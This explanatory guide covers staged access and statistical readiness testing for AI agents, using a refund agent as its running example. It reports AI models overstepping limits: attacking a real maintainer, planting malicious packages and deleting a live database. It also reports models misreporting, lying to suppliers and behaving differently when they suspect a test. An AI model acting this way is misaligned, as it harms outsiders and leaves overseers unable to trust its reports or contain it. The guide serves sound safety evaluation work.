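This matters for the shop, whose agent requests a refund at call 16 and may have read its instructions at the start. The result of the charge lookup at call 15 could repeat the $50 limit and the rule about whose orders the agent may touch. Nobody has shown that such a reminder helps refund agents, but adding it takes almost no effort. If the shop includes the reminder in tests, it should include it in production too.

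When Anthropic gave the internal research model a command for ending a broken task without penalty, the model used it in every rerun within four turns of finding that its intended target was gone. Without the command, but with clear proof that the internet was real, the model left the real systems alone and always began searching for a simulated target instead. A model searching this way may eventually mistake another real system for its target.

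Reruns like these have two weaknesses. They start in the middle of a transcript, so the model may carry on with what it was already doing. In the longer reruns, a Claude model also wrote the tool replies, and it could not reproduce the original systems exactly. These weaknesses affect every version, so the differences between versions are more trustworthy than any single percentage.

### AISI's reruns of its own incident

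Järviniemi and colleagues studied how much evidence it would take to stop Mythos 5 from attacking the maintainer of a real open-source project, as it had in AISI's July incident. They edited the compaction summary, a digest of earlier work that a harness makes when the full history gets too long. They made up to 16 edits, which stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. The model then continued for up to 50 turns with simulated tools.

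After about four edits, Mythos 5, when asked, said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. It still attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 percent.

In Anthropic's reruns, by contrast, one clear line was enough to stop the model from taking the original route. This may be because the line was in the output the model had just read, while the edits were part of a long summary that the model could work past for dozens of turns. The tasks also differed, so this is only a plausible explanation.

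Mythos 5 reasoned that the maintainer was simulated partly because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. That reason was invalid, since plenty of human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid justification and found that all of them supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. If these had been honest mistakes, some would probably have supported the view that the maintainer was real.

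The most useful finding for test designers is the gap between what the models said and what they did. Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm. The gap depended partly on how the question was worded. Still, before the shop approves its agent, it has to watch what the agent does at call 16 rather than rely on the agent's answer to "Would you refund an order without checking the customer's identity?"

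### Simulated replications and their confound

Because reruns begin with an attack already under way, Anthropic also built simulations from scratch. In one, the agent had to capture a flag that it could reach only by going outside the stated scope. The researchers counted severely harmful actions, such as planting a malicious package, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. Across 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one such action in 82 percent, Claude Opus 5 in 31 percent and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent. The gap between Mythos 5 and the newer models is far too large to be chance, but the newer two differ by only about three runs.

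None of these percentages estimates how often agents behave badly in production. The auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often agents doing real work face an impossible task and unclear permission.

They also have a confound. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had written, correctly, that something about the situation was fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76 percent of its harmful runs. In the other 24 percent, it accepted that the computer systems were real but decided that the people were bots or actors. That inference was reasonable if the people's messages read like a language model's writing.

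To see what this means for production, suppose an agent takes its environment to be simulated in a share q of cases. It causes harm in a share h of those cases and a share k of the rest. Then

overall rate of harm = q × h + (1 − q) × k

q can be much higher in a simulation than in real use. If the shop's agent mistook the live shop for a simulation in 1 percent of cases, acted recklessly in 30 percent of those, and never did so otherwise, it would cause harm in 3 cases per 1,000. According to Anthropic, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 concluded less often than Mythos 5 that they were in a simulation (a lower q), and were less likely to act harmfully when they reached that conclusion (a lower h).

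But the formula assumes that the belief comes before the behaviour. If an agent decides that its surroundings are fake because that lets it finish the task, then q depends on the task and rises when the agent gets stuck. An average over easy cases would then understate the risk. The shop should look for remarks such as "this is only a test account" in cases where the agent can't find the order or the payment service keeps failing, and run more of these cases.

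The same behaviour appears outside hacking exercises. Anthropic gave models ordinary software and data tasks that they couldn't complete without testing or crossing the boundary of a simulated sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59 percent of runs, Opus 5 in 15 percent and Mythos 5.1 in none.

### Whether to tell an agent that it is in a simulation

Testers could avoid some of this confusion by telling the agent the truth. The case for doing so has four premises:

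1. The statement is true.
2. An agent that knows it is in a simulation will show its full abilities.
3. What it does there is a good guide to what it would do in production.
4. Nothing it does can hurt anyone.

The statement is true only while the isolation holds, as Anthropic's incidents showed. A tester can check the isolation before a run but can't guarantee that it will hold for the next 30 hours.

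The point about abilities is the strongest. When a test measures what an agent can do, it makes sense to tell the agent which targets exist for practice. The internal research model spent about 50,000 tokens working out whether its internet connection was real, and a clear statement might have saved that effort. A model that thought the targets were real might also hold back in a dangerous exercise and look less capable than it is.

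The third premise fails for a test of how an agent behaves. Anthropic reran the internal research model from the point where it had recognised a real company, and wrote the first sentence of the model's reasoning for it. The model backed off in every rerun that began with a statement that the environment was real, in none that began with a statement that it was simulated, and in 14 percent of those that began with a neutral sentence. A sentence in the model's own reasoning probably has more influence than one in a tester's prompt, so telling the model in the prompt that the environment is simulated might have a smaller effect. Even so, if testers tell an agent at the start that nothing is real, they measure how it behaves when it thinks its actions have no consequences.

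When an agent is told that it is in a test, nobody can get hurt as long as that is true. If the sandbox leaks, the agent's actions reach real people while its prompt gives it a reason to ignore them. Disclosure therefore does the most harm when the sandbox has already failed.

Developers train agents largely in simulations, so agents may learn to assume that they are in one whenever they are unsure. They may also learn that harm doesn't matter in simulations, and carry both lessons into real work. Anthropic considers this possible and found some examples. In one training task, Mythos 5 paid for a ticket with a colleague's card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway. It used this excuse for reckless or dishonest acts in about 0.025 percent of its training episodes.

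The evidence that this caused the later behaviour is weak. Such excuses fell from 0.65 to 0.14 percent of episodes during Mythos 5's training, in the kinds of task where they mostly occurred. Late in its training, Opus 5 made them slightly more often, at 0.21 percent, yet it did far less harm in the simulated replication. Anthropic found no definite root cause.

If the worry is right, not telling agents that they are in a simulation would not solve the problem, since they can notice that a website is fake on their own. Rewarding restraint inside simulations looks more useful. Anthropic trained a version of Mythos 5 on more tasks of this kind, including impossible ones in which the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. That version averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model. This matters more to developers than to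 the shop, because testing a model doesn't change it unless someone later trains it on the results.

Testers could instead tell the agent that a simulation is real. That might make the agent more careful, but it is a lie, and agents are getting better at spotting simulations. A model that learned to distrust such statements might also ignore a true one in production, and only a true and unambiguous statement stopped Mythos 5 from uploading its package.

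In a test of conduct, it is better not to say whether the environment is real, and to give the agent permissions and limits that apply either way. An instruction such as "Treat every customer and payment as real" still applies even if the agent's actions reach systems outside the sandbox. In a test of ability, the prompt can name the practice targets and tell the agent to treat everything else as real.

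The shop can also measure how much its agent's behaviour depends on believing that a case is real. It could run the same cases twice in the sealed environment, once with the normal prompt and once with an added line saying that this is a practice account and no money will move. If the agent skips the identity check in 1 percent of normal cases and 3 percent of cases with the added line, its care depends partly on thinking the money is real. Detecting a difference that small would take about 770 cases in each group. If the rates are the same, the agent may be equally careful either way, or it may have recognised the test from the start. To tell which, the shop would need to compare its results with supervised cases involving real customers.

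## Actions that can be undone and access in stages

Supervised cases with real customers require some access to live systems. The shop can limit any damage by starting with actions that are easy to undo and adding the others in stages.

### Sorting actions by how to undo them

| Class | What it takes to undo | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Nothing, because nothing changed | Opening the refund policy |
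| Reversible | Restoring the earlier value | Changing a delivery address before the parcel leaves |
| Compensable | A further action that makes up for the first | Refunding the wrong customer, then asking for the money back |
| Irreversible | Nothing can undo it | A customer reads a false email, or a stranger sees her address |

Compensation is less certain than restoring a value because it usually needs someone else's cooperation. A customer who got $38 by mistake may have spent it or may ignore the shop's message.

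One request can have effects in several classes, and the shop should classify it by the effect that is hardest to undo. If the agent refunds the lamp and gives "fraudulent" as the reason, the customer goes on a block list and gets a receipt for a refund she never requested. The shop can take her off the list and ask for the money back, but it can't undo her having seen the receipt.

Whether an action can be undone also changes over time. An employee can correct an address until the courier collects the parcel, and can delete an email while it waits in the outgoing queue. How much harm an action could do is separate from whether it can be undone. Nobody can unsend an email that thanks a customer for her message, but it hardly needs an employee's approval.

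A well-known incident shows why a team has to test whether it can undo an agent's actions rather than rely on what the agent says. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur who was building an application with it. He had told the agent to make no changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and recovered the data. The rollback succeeded only because a working earlier version existed. Replit's chief executive said afterwards that the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones and add a mode in which the agent can only plan.

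### Cases that are hard to classify

Reading data changes nothing in the shop's database, but it can't be undone if it shows private data to the wrong person. In *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) cite a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, since patched, through which a specially written email could expose sensitive data without the user doing anything. The shop can treat a lookup of the current customer's order as an ordinary read, but it should treat a search across all customers as a possible leak.

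An agent can make so many reversible changes that the shop can't undo them all in time. Suppose it wrongly edits 5,000 delivery addresses. An employee can fix one in two minutes, but fixing them all by hand would take about 167 hours, and many parcels would leave before then. A script could restore the addresses in seconds if the shop had saved the old ones.

Promises are also hard to undo, because they may change no data at all. Andon Labs, a company that gives AI agents real businesses to run, had an agent in charge of an office vending machine that held a "Happy Hour" sale with everything priced at $1. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the agent agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck at that price and let one customer buy $50,000 of credit for $1,000. It later cancelled orders from the sale. Cancelling an order restores the database, but the customer has still read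 the offer. These customers were mostly playing with the agent, whereas the shop's customers might insist on getting what they were promised.

Doing nothing can be irreversible too. If the agent ignores a complaint for long enough, the customer may lose the chance to dispute the charge with her bank.

A user may describe an action as easier to undo than it is. In the building-permit scenario by Jia and colleagues, the simulated user urged the agent to update the permit, saying any remaining mismatch could be "corrected later". Correcting the record afterwards would not protect anyone who had already moved into an unsafe building.

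### A simulated vending business and a real one

The best-known comparison between a simulated business and a real one uses vending machines. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave agents $500 and a simulated machine to stock. A language model wrote the suppliers' emails, using information about real suppliers, and a formula calculated daily sales from prices, the day of the week and the weather. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended its five runs with an average of $2,218 and a low of $476. The one person who tried the task for comparison ended with $844.

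Anthropic and Andon Labs then had a newer model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that the shop lost money. The agent sold metal cubes for less than they cost, gave a discount to almost anyone who argued for one, and for a time told customers to pay into an account it had made up. Even this shop was partly simulated, since the agent's email tool couldn't send real email and Andon Labs played the wholesalers.

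The simulation had given some warning of these problems. In one run, the agent treated its stock as delivered when it hadn't arrived, declared the business closed, and tried to contact the FBI about the $2 daily fee. In the real shop, the agent made up a conversation with an employee who didn't exist, said it would deliver products in person wearing a blue blazer, and tried to email Anthropic's security staff. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode in the real shop, but in both cases the agent kept acting on a false assumption.

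The simulation couldn't have shown the discounts because it represented customers with a formula, which can't negotiate. In PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson says the biggest reason for the worse results was that real customers could talk to the agent.

Later in 2025, Anthropic switched to newer models, gave the agent better tools, and made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them. After that, the agent rarely had a losing week, according to Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025). The changes overlapped, so their individual effects can't be separated. The employees who were its customers had also grown tired of pressing for discounts, so Anthropic handed the agent over to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who were new to it.

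Andon Labs used what it learned from real machines to improve the simulation. *Vending-Bench 2* adds suppliers who try to cheat, late deliveries and unhappy customers who demand refunds. The simulated agents made the opposite mistake from the real one. In the second phase of Project Vend, which ran a real shop, an AI "CEO" set over the shopkeeper tripled the number of refunds. In simulation, Claude Opus 5 paid customers only $8.54 across six runs, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. In one run, it reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and had no clear penalty. GPT-5.6 Sol won despite paying $655.

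The models in this comparison were different, and the instructions in Vending-Bench 2 tell agents that only their final bank balance counts, so the comparison doesn't show that simulation makes agents stingy. It does show that a high simulated profit can hide bad conduct. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, the second-highest result so far, while lying to suppliers and keeping goods it hadn't paid for. A profit also doesn't prove that an agent is useful. In *AutoVend* (2026), another vending simulation, four of five agents did worse than a simple rule-based program.

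Some models also recognise that they are in a simulation. A slide published by AI Engineer (2026) quotes Claude Fable 5 as reasoning that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". The Chinese outlet 新智元, in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), reports that Claude Fable 5.2 remembered the benchmark's paper and took a supplier's closure for a trap. It also placed only small orders, so it missed bulk discounts, and it came 12th. Its suspicion may have made it cautious, but the report doesn't establish that.

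### Real businesses as evidence

Real businesses avoid these problems but produce little data. Andon Labs also has an agent managing a café in Stockholm, and *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café records fewer than ten purchases on most days. Conditions also change between trials. In the conference talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) describes replacing Gemini, the café's first model, with GPT-5.5. Profits looked better afterwards, but Gemini had managed the opening weeks, when newspaper coverage brought unusual customers.

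A single failure in a real business also doesn't show how often it would happen again. To estimate this, Andon Labs copies a real environment with its full history, then continues from that point in simulation. After Gemini, which was running a radio station, played a song associated with Nazi marches at a listener's request, the company copied the station and gave four models the same request 25 times each. Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90 percent of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash more than half the time, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did. A model that never played the song in 25 trials could still have a true rate as high as about 11 percent.

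After a bad refund, the shop could likewise restore its working copies to the moment before call 16 and rerun the agent's decision to see whether the mistake was a fluke.

Tests on live websites and services, such as AssistantBench and DynamicMCPBench, can show that an agent struggles with broken pages or changed layouts. They show little about how it handles other people's money, because they mostly avoid actions with consequences.

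### Steps between a sandbox and full access

Each of these mechanisms gives an agent part of the access it would have in production.

| Mechanism | How it works | What it shows that a sandbox can't | What it distorts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | The agent proposes actions on live cases, and the harness carries out none of them | Decisions on the shop's real mix of cases | The agent never sees the results of its actions |
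| Dry run | Software checks one request against live data and reports what it would do | Whether current data and permissions allow the action | The data may change before the real request |
| Read-only credentials | The agent's key can look things up but not change them | How the agent copes with real, messy records | Attempts to act return errors |
| Test accounts | The agent acts on live accounts that the shop owns | Real delays, fees and notifications | The orders are tidy and the customers are employees |
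| Human approval | An employee accepts or rejects each action | The real results of accepted actions | The employee removes some mistakes first |
| Spending and rate caps | Software refuses requests above a limit | Unsupervised conduct, at a limited cost | Larger amounts go untested |
| Delayed execution | An action waits before it takes effect | Whether staff catch real mistakes in time | The agent and the customer wait longer than usual |
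| Small share of cases | The agent handles a few percent of cases alone | Real customers' reactions | Rare failures may not appear |

### Proposing without acting

In shadow mode, the agent works on a real message while an employee handles the case as usual. In the lamp case, the agent can make its first 12 calls on live systems because those calls only read data. At call 13 it writes an email proposing $38, which the harness records but doesn't send. The customer then replies to the employee's email. If the employee offered her store credit, her reply makes no sense as an answer to the agent's email, so the agent can't continue its version of the case.

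The shop can restart the agent after each of the employee's steps and ask what it would do next. This covers the whole case, but the agent never has to continue from its own earlier mistakes. Suppose the agent gets 98 percent of steps right when it starts from the employee's work. Working on its own, it would make at least one mistake in about 33 percent of 20-step cases if its errors were independent. The real figure could be higher, because one mistake can lead to another.

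Shadow mode also can't show the results of a decision that wasn't carried out. If the agent would have refused a refund that the employee paid, the shop doesn't learn how the customer would have reacted to a refusal. Petersson describes a café agent that made a mistake of this kind. It concluded that the café's opening hours were ideal because there were no sales outside them, but the café had never opened at any other time.

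Agreement with employees is an imperfect score for the agent, because employees make mistakes and some cases have two acceptable answers. When the agent and the employee disagree, a reviewer should judge both answers without knowing who gave which.

The shop should use read-only credentials for shadow mode, because an agent told not to act can still use a working key. It also needs a stand-in for the refund tool that returns "proposal recorded, no refund made". If the agent gets an error instead, it may look for another way to make the refund. In the 2026 incidents, agents looked for other ways to finish their tasks when they couldn't do so as intended.

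A dry run can check a single proposal more closely. Before call 16, the shop's gateway could read the live charge and report that a $38 refund would leave $52. If an employee then refunds the lamp by hand, that result is out of date, so the software has to repeat the check when it issues the real refund.

Test accounts let a shop make a few real payments with almost no money at risk. For example, an employee can buy a lamp with a company card and ask the agent for a refund. Because the refund passes through real banks, the shop can see how long it stays pending and whether the customer gets a second email from Stripe. Someone has to tell the warehouse not to ship the lamp.

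### Acting with approval

Human approval is useful for actions that are hard to undo. After a customer pretended to have a $1 million budget, one of Andon Labs' vending agents tried to email the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licensing its algorithms, but a human reviewer stopped the email. At the company's San Francisco store, an agent recommended dismissing an employee who had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that people reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

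The software has to enforce the approval. In the permit scenario, the need for a supervisor's confirmation appeared only in the records, and the tool worked without that confirmation. Jia and colleagues found that an explicit warning about the agent's limits reduced unsafe behaviour for most types of risk, but a warning is weaker than a tool that blocks the action. In its second phase, Project Vend enforced approval by giving the agent no way to pay. The agent could browse suppliers' websites but had to ask a person before every purchase.

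An employee should approve one exact request, such as a single $38 refund on the lamp charge. If the agent could then omit the amount from the request, approval for $38 could lead to a $90 refund.

The approval screen should take its facts from the payment system, because the agent's own account may be false. One of Andon Labs' agents, running on GPT-5, insisted that it used a script to fill an Amazon cart for a person to check. It had no such script, but it gave the script's name and listed its inputs. Qi and colleagues similarly note that explanations that don't reflect how an agent really decided can lead people to trust it too much.

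People who approve hundreds of correct refunds may stop reading them carefully. The shop can measure this by mixing in proposals with known mistakes, which the software never carries out even if they are approved. If an employee accepts 6 of 20, about 30 percent of similar mistakes would get through, though with so few examples the true share could be from 12 to 54 percent.

A second model is a poor check on the first if both have the same weaknesses. The CEO agent in Project Vend rejected more than a hundred of the shopkeeper's requests for lenient treatment of customers, but it approved about eight times as many. Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic found that they shared many blind spots.

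The agent also needs something sensible to do while it waits for an employee. At Andon Labs, staff paid refunds by hand, and once they didn't respond for a while when customers were asking for their money. The CEO agent, in its reasoning, called this a "nuclear" payment crisis and created many pointless notes and tasks. The shop's agent could instead tell the customer when to expect an answer and close the case until an employee responds.

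### Acting alone within limits

A cap on each refund doesn't limit the total, because the agent can make many small refunds. It also doesn't protect a single order, since an agent that can't refund $90 at once could refund $50 and then $40. The shop therefore needs limits per order, per hour and per day. With a limit of five refunds an hour, an agent that kept refunding $38 by mistake would cost the shop at most $190 an hour. The daily limit should cover any 24-hour period. If it resets at midnight, a faulty agent could spend two days' allowance in the few minutes around midnight.

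A delayed action can be cancelled until it runs. If the shop holds each refund for an hour, an employee can cancel a wrong one before any money moves. The delay helps only if a person or program checks the queue during that hour. The refund tool should return "queued, not yet paid" so that the agent doesn't mistake the wait for a failure and try again. The shop also has to hold the confirmation email, or a customer may read about a refund that the shop then cancels.

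When the agent starts to handle a small share of cases alone, software should choose those cases at random. If employees choose, they may hand over the easy ones, which would make the agent's results look too good. All messages about one order should go to the same handler. The shop should compare the agent's cases with employees' cases from the same weeks, because customers may behave unusually at first, as they did in Project Vend and at the café.

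The shop can end the trial at any time by sending new cases back to employees. That doesn't repair the cases the agent has already handled, so the shop needs a list of every customer the agent emailed and every record it changed.

### The refund agent, stage by stage

Suppose the shop gets 100 refund cases a day, with an average refund of $25. The losses below would occur if the software limits worked but the agent got every case wrong, and the employee in the approval stage accepted every mistake.

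| Stage | What the agent may do | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Use test keys and invented customers | No money |
| Shadow mode | Read the current customer's live records and propose actions | No money, but private data could leak |
| Test accounts | Refund 20 live orders that employees placed with company cards | Payment fees |
| Approval | Handle 20 cases a day, with an employee approving each refund and email; $700 limit in any 24 hours | $700 a day, and 20 customers misinformed |
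| Small share | Handle 5 cases a day alone; up to $50 per order and $200 in any 24 hours, with a one-hour hold | $200 a day, and 5 customers misinformed |
| Larger share | Handle 50 cases a day alone; same limit per order, $1,500 in any 24 hours | $1,500 a day, and 50 customers misinformed |

In the last stage, the total limit can't be much lower than this, because 50 correct refunds on a normal day would cost about $1,250. A tighter limit would stop legitimate refunds when the shop was busy.

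These are losses per day, so the total grows until someone notices the fault. A fault that starts on Friday evening and goes unnoticed until Monday evening could cost $600 in the small-share stage and $4,500 in the last one. An employee who checks a few refunds every day, including weekends, would reduce the loss more cheaply than a lower limit would. How many cases each stage needs before moving to the next is a statistical question.

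Spending limits don't cover the agent's emails, which can't be undone once customers have read them. The shop can reduce the risk by enforcing its rule that the agent emails only the current customer, and by having software fill in the amount and date of each confirmation from the payment record. The agent could still offer something it shouldn't in its other messages, so an employee should keep reading a sample of those at every stage.

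## Deciding when an agent is ready for real access

Software limits cap how much the refund agent can lose in a day, but the shop still has to decide when to move the agent to the next stage. An agent is ready for a set of permissions if the evidence shows that the loss it could cause with them over a stated period is within a stated tolerable amount. Readiness therefore depends on the permissions and the tolerable loss as well as the agent, so the same agent can be ready to make 100 refunds but not 10,000.

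The agent, the permissions and the loss all have to be specific. The agent includes the harness, prompt and tools as well as the model. The permissions include the spending limits and the number of cases. The loss has to include harm to other people. The shop can decide to risk $150 of its own money, but it can't accept the risk of a leaked address on a customer's behalf.

Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* reports the view, from a December 2025 meeting of national institutes, that an evaluation has to fit the system's domain, use case and audience. France's evaluation institute, INESIA, advises evaluators with limited resources to start with the decision their work will inform and the results that would change it, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). For the shop, this means writing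 down how much loss it can tolerate before the tests start, because once it has the results it may be tempted to choose a figure that the agent happens to meet.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose the agent has completed n test cases without a bad refund. If its true chance of a bad refund is p per case and the runs are independent, the probability of a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

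(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend this rule, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. For the shop, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 percent after 300 clean runs.

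The agent's true failure rate may be far below the 1 percent upper bound, but 300 runs are too few to show it.

A requirement of 300 clean runs is also harder to meet than it sounds. An agent that makes one bad refund in 500 runs has about a 45 percent chance of making at least one in 300. With exactly one failure in 300, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 1.6 percent. The shop might then edit the prompt and try again, which is reasonable once or twice. But if the edits change nothing and the true rate is 1 percent, ten attempts give the agent about a 40 percent chance of at least one clean record. The shop should count its attempts and use new cases each time to avoid tuning the prompt to the old ones.

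### Adding the fidelity gap

The bound so far applies only to the test environment. If each reply in a 20-call case differs from production by at most ε = 0.001, any outcome can be up to about 2 percentage points more common in production than in the test. Adding the two parts gives a ceiling on the production rate:

ceiling = 3/n + 1 − (1 − ε)^T = 1% + 2% = 3%

The agent could therefore issue up to about 300 bad refunds in 10,000, which would cost $15,000 at $50 each. If the first stage is limited to 100 refunds, it could issue up to about 3 bad ones, which would cost $150.

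| Clean sandbox runs | Left by sampling | Left by the fidelity gap | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

No number of runs in the same sandbox can bring the ceiling below 2 percent, but the shop can get below that with a more faithful sandbox. If ε is 0.0001, the gap shrinks to 0.2 points, and 300 clean runs give a ceiling of 1.2 percent.

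The value of ε is itself an estimate. If the shop bases it on 3,000 matched calls without a mismatch, each of its two bounds holds with 95 percent confidence, so both hold together with at least 90 percent confidence. To be 95 percent confident in the 3 percent ceiling, the shop would need about 370 clean runs and 3,700 matched calls.

The ceiling also limits only the average number of bad refunds, so the actual number can be higher. *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) criticises using 3 as a limit on the number of events in future trials. If the true rate were 3 percent, 100 refunds would include more than three bad ones about 35 percent of the time, and more than six about 3 percent. The shop should therefore be prepared to lose $300 in the first stage.

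An upper bound on an agent's failure rate is also a poor estimate of the rate itself. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper bounds can backfire when people use them in later decisions. Suppose one agent has 300 clean runs and another has 70 failures in 10,000. The second has the lower upper bound, about 0.85 percent against 1 percent. But if every failure rate seemed equally likely before testing, the best estimate is about 0.33 percent for the first agent and 0.7 percent for the second. A team that compared only upper bounds would probably choose the worse agent. Best estimates are more useful for choosing between agents, though upper bounds still help in deciding how much to put at risk.

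### When the calculation fails

The 3 percent figure depends on several assumptions, and the shop can violate any of them without noticing.

| Assumption | How it could fail at the shop | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and production have the same mix of tasks | Every test concerns damaged goods, but many customers write about late parcels | The bound doesn't apply to late parcels |
| Runs are independent | The 300 runs are 30 cases repeated ten times | If the agent always handles a case the same way, n is really 30 and the sandbox bound is about 10% |
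| Nobody is trying to cause failures | A customer finds wording that gets an undeserved refund, and posts it online | A failure that was rare in tests becomes common |
| Software caps the loss per case | The agent promises a customer a $900 replacement by email | A bad case costs far more than $50 |
| The grader is right | It misses half of the bad refunds | 300 clean verdicts leave up to 2% in the sandbox |

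Deliberate fraud is the hardest of these to handle statistically because fraudsters choose which cases the agent sees. If one phrase in 1,000 fools the agent, random tests will rarely include it, but a fraudster who knows it can use it every time. Limiting refunds per customer helps more against fraud than running another thousand tests.

### How many live cases each stage needs

Live refunds have no fidelity gap, so the shop can apply 3/n to them directly. A hundred live refunds without a failure put the same 3 percent ceiling on the failure rate as the sandbox calculation, and 150 lower it to 2 percent. No number of runs in the current sandbox can bring it below that. At 20 refunds a day with employee approval, 150 take about eight days. The shop has to count a wrong proposal as a failure even if the employee rejects it, because the agent will later act without that employee.

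Suppose the shop will accept an average loss of $200 over the first 100 refunds that the agent makes alone, and $500 a month once it makes 50 a day. The sandbox evidence is enough for the first 100 refunds, where the average loss would be at most $150. It isn't enough for 1,500 refunds a month, where a 3 percent error rate would cost $2,250. To stay within $500, the shop needs evidence that the error rate is at most 0.67 percent, which would take 450 live refunds without an error.

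The agent could make 350 of these refunds with approval in 18 days, and then 100 without approval in 20 days, at five a day. Adding the two groups together assumes that the agent behaves the same with and without approval. If the unsupervised refunds go noticeably worse, the shop should rely only on those.

These ceilings are separate from the hard limits in the software. With a limit of $200 a day, an agent that got everything wrong for 20 days, unnoticed, could cost the shop $4,000. Unlike the $150 figure, this one doesn't depend on the assumptions above, only on the software enforcing the limit. The shop should start only if it could survive losing $4,000.

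### The argument for early access

One argument holds that some real contact should come early, before sandbox testing is complete:

1. To decide how much access to give, a team needs to know how often its agent fails in production.
2. Sandbox runs can't show this more precisely than the fidelity gap allows.
3. Only contact with production shows how large that gap is.
4. A small first stage with enforced limits costs little, even if it goes badly.
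5. The team should therefore allow some real contact early.

The table of ceilings supports the second premise. The third premise is a little too strong, because read-only access and shadow mode already reveal much of the gap. But neither shows how people respond to the agent's actions, as when customers in Project Vend argued for discounts.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. That premise holds for refunds capped at $50 each and $200 a day, but not for an agent with strong hacking skills and an open internet connection, because running the agent fewer times doesn't limit what it can do in a single run.

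### The argument for waiting

The opposing argument starts from the people outside the test:

1. A capable agent with real access can cause harm that nothing outside the agent limits.
2. Some of the people it could harm never agreed to take part.
3. A short trial doesn't limit this harm, because one run can be enough.
4. Nobody should impose unlimited risks on people who haven't agreed to them while safer ways to learn remain.
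5. Access should therefore wait.

UK AISI's July incident supports the first three premises. UK AISI had to work with GitHub to remove what its agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted. It hadn't told the agents not to deceive people, because that hadn't clearly seemed necessary for models with alignment training. It now holds that evaluators should limit in advance how far an agent can go beyond its task, and that containment shouldn't depend on the model's choices. The incident shows that serious harm was possible, but it gives little evidence of how likely that harm was, since the investigation found no resulting harm.

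The fourth premise is reasonable, but the argument leaves out what the team is waiting for. If it is waiting for more clean runs in the same sandbox, it could wait forever without getting below 2 percent. Waiting is useful if something specific will change, such as a new limit on what the agent can reach or a more realistic test environment. But if employees already get 2 percent of refunds wrong, customers still face mistakes while the team waits.

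The two arguments differ mainly on whether anything outside the agent limits the harm, and the answer can vary by permission. The shop can allow $50 refunds early. It should wait before letting the agent write emails that no one reviews, and it may never need to let the agent search all customers' records.

### Rare disasters

If the agent does something disastrous in one case out of 10,000, there is a 99 percent chance that it won't happen in a first stage of 100 refunds. Early access is therefore a good way to find common failures but not rare ones.

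Delaying access to run more tests doesn't solve this either. The shop would need 30,000 clean runs to rule out a disaster rate above one in 10,000 in the sandbox, and the 2-point fidelity gap would still be 200 times that rate. Forcing rare conditions, such as a payment timeout in every test, can reveal only disasters whose triggers someone has already thought of.

Whether a failure rate is acceptable then depends on how much harm the worst failure would do. If the worst outcome is a wrong $50 refund, a rate of one in 10,000 costs half a cent per case on average. If it is a leak of the customer database that costs $1 million, the same rate costs $100 per case, more than the refunds themselves. The shop should prevent that leak by giving the agent access to only the current customer's records. The case for waiting is much stronger for an agent whose job requires an uncapped permission, because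 its access can't be limited this way.

### Agents that recognise tests

An agent that behaves well only when it recognises a test can produce a clean test record that is weak evidence of how it will behave in production. In theory, the fidelity gap already accounts for this. An agent can recognise a test only from something it reads, so if its instructions, cases and replies were almost identical to production's, it would almost never have a reason to behave differently. In practice, comparisons between the sandbox and the real service usually ignore identifiers and timestamps, which may be the details that reveal the test. The measured ε can then be 0.001 even though the agent can tell it is in the sandbox.

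If the agent recognised 90 percent of the tests as tests and behaved perfectly in those, only 30 of the 300 clean runs would be informative. The upper bound on its failure rate in cases it takes to be real would be about 10 percent, not 1 percent.

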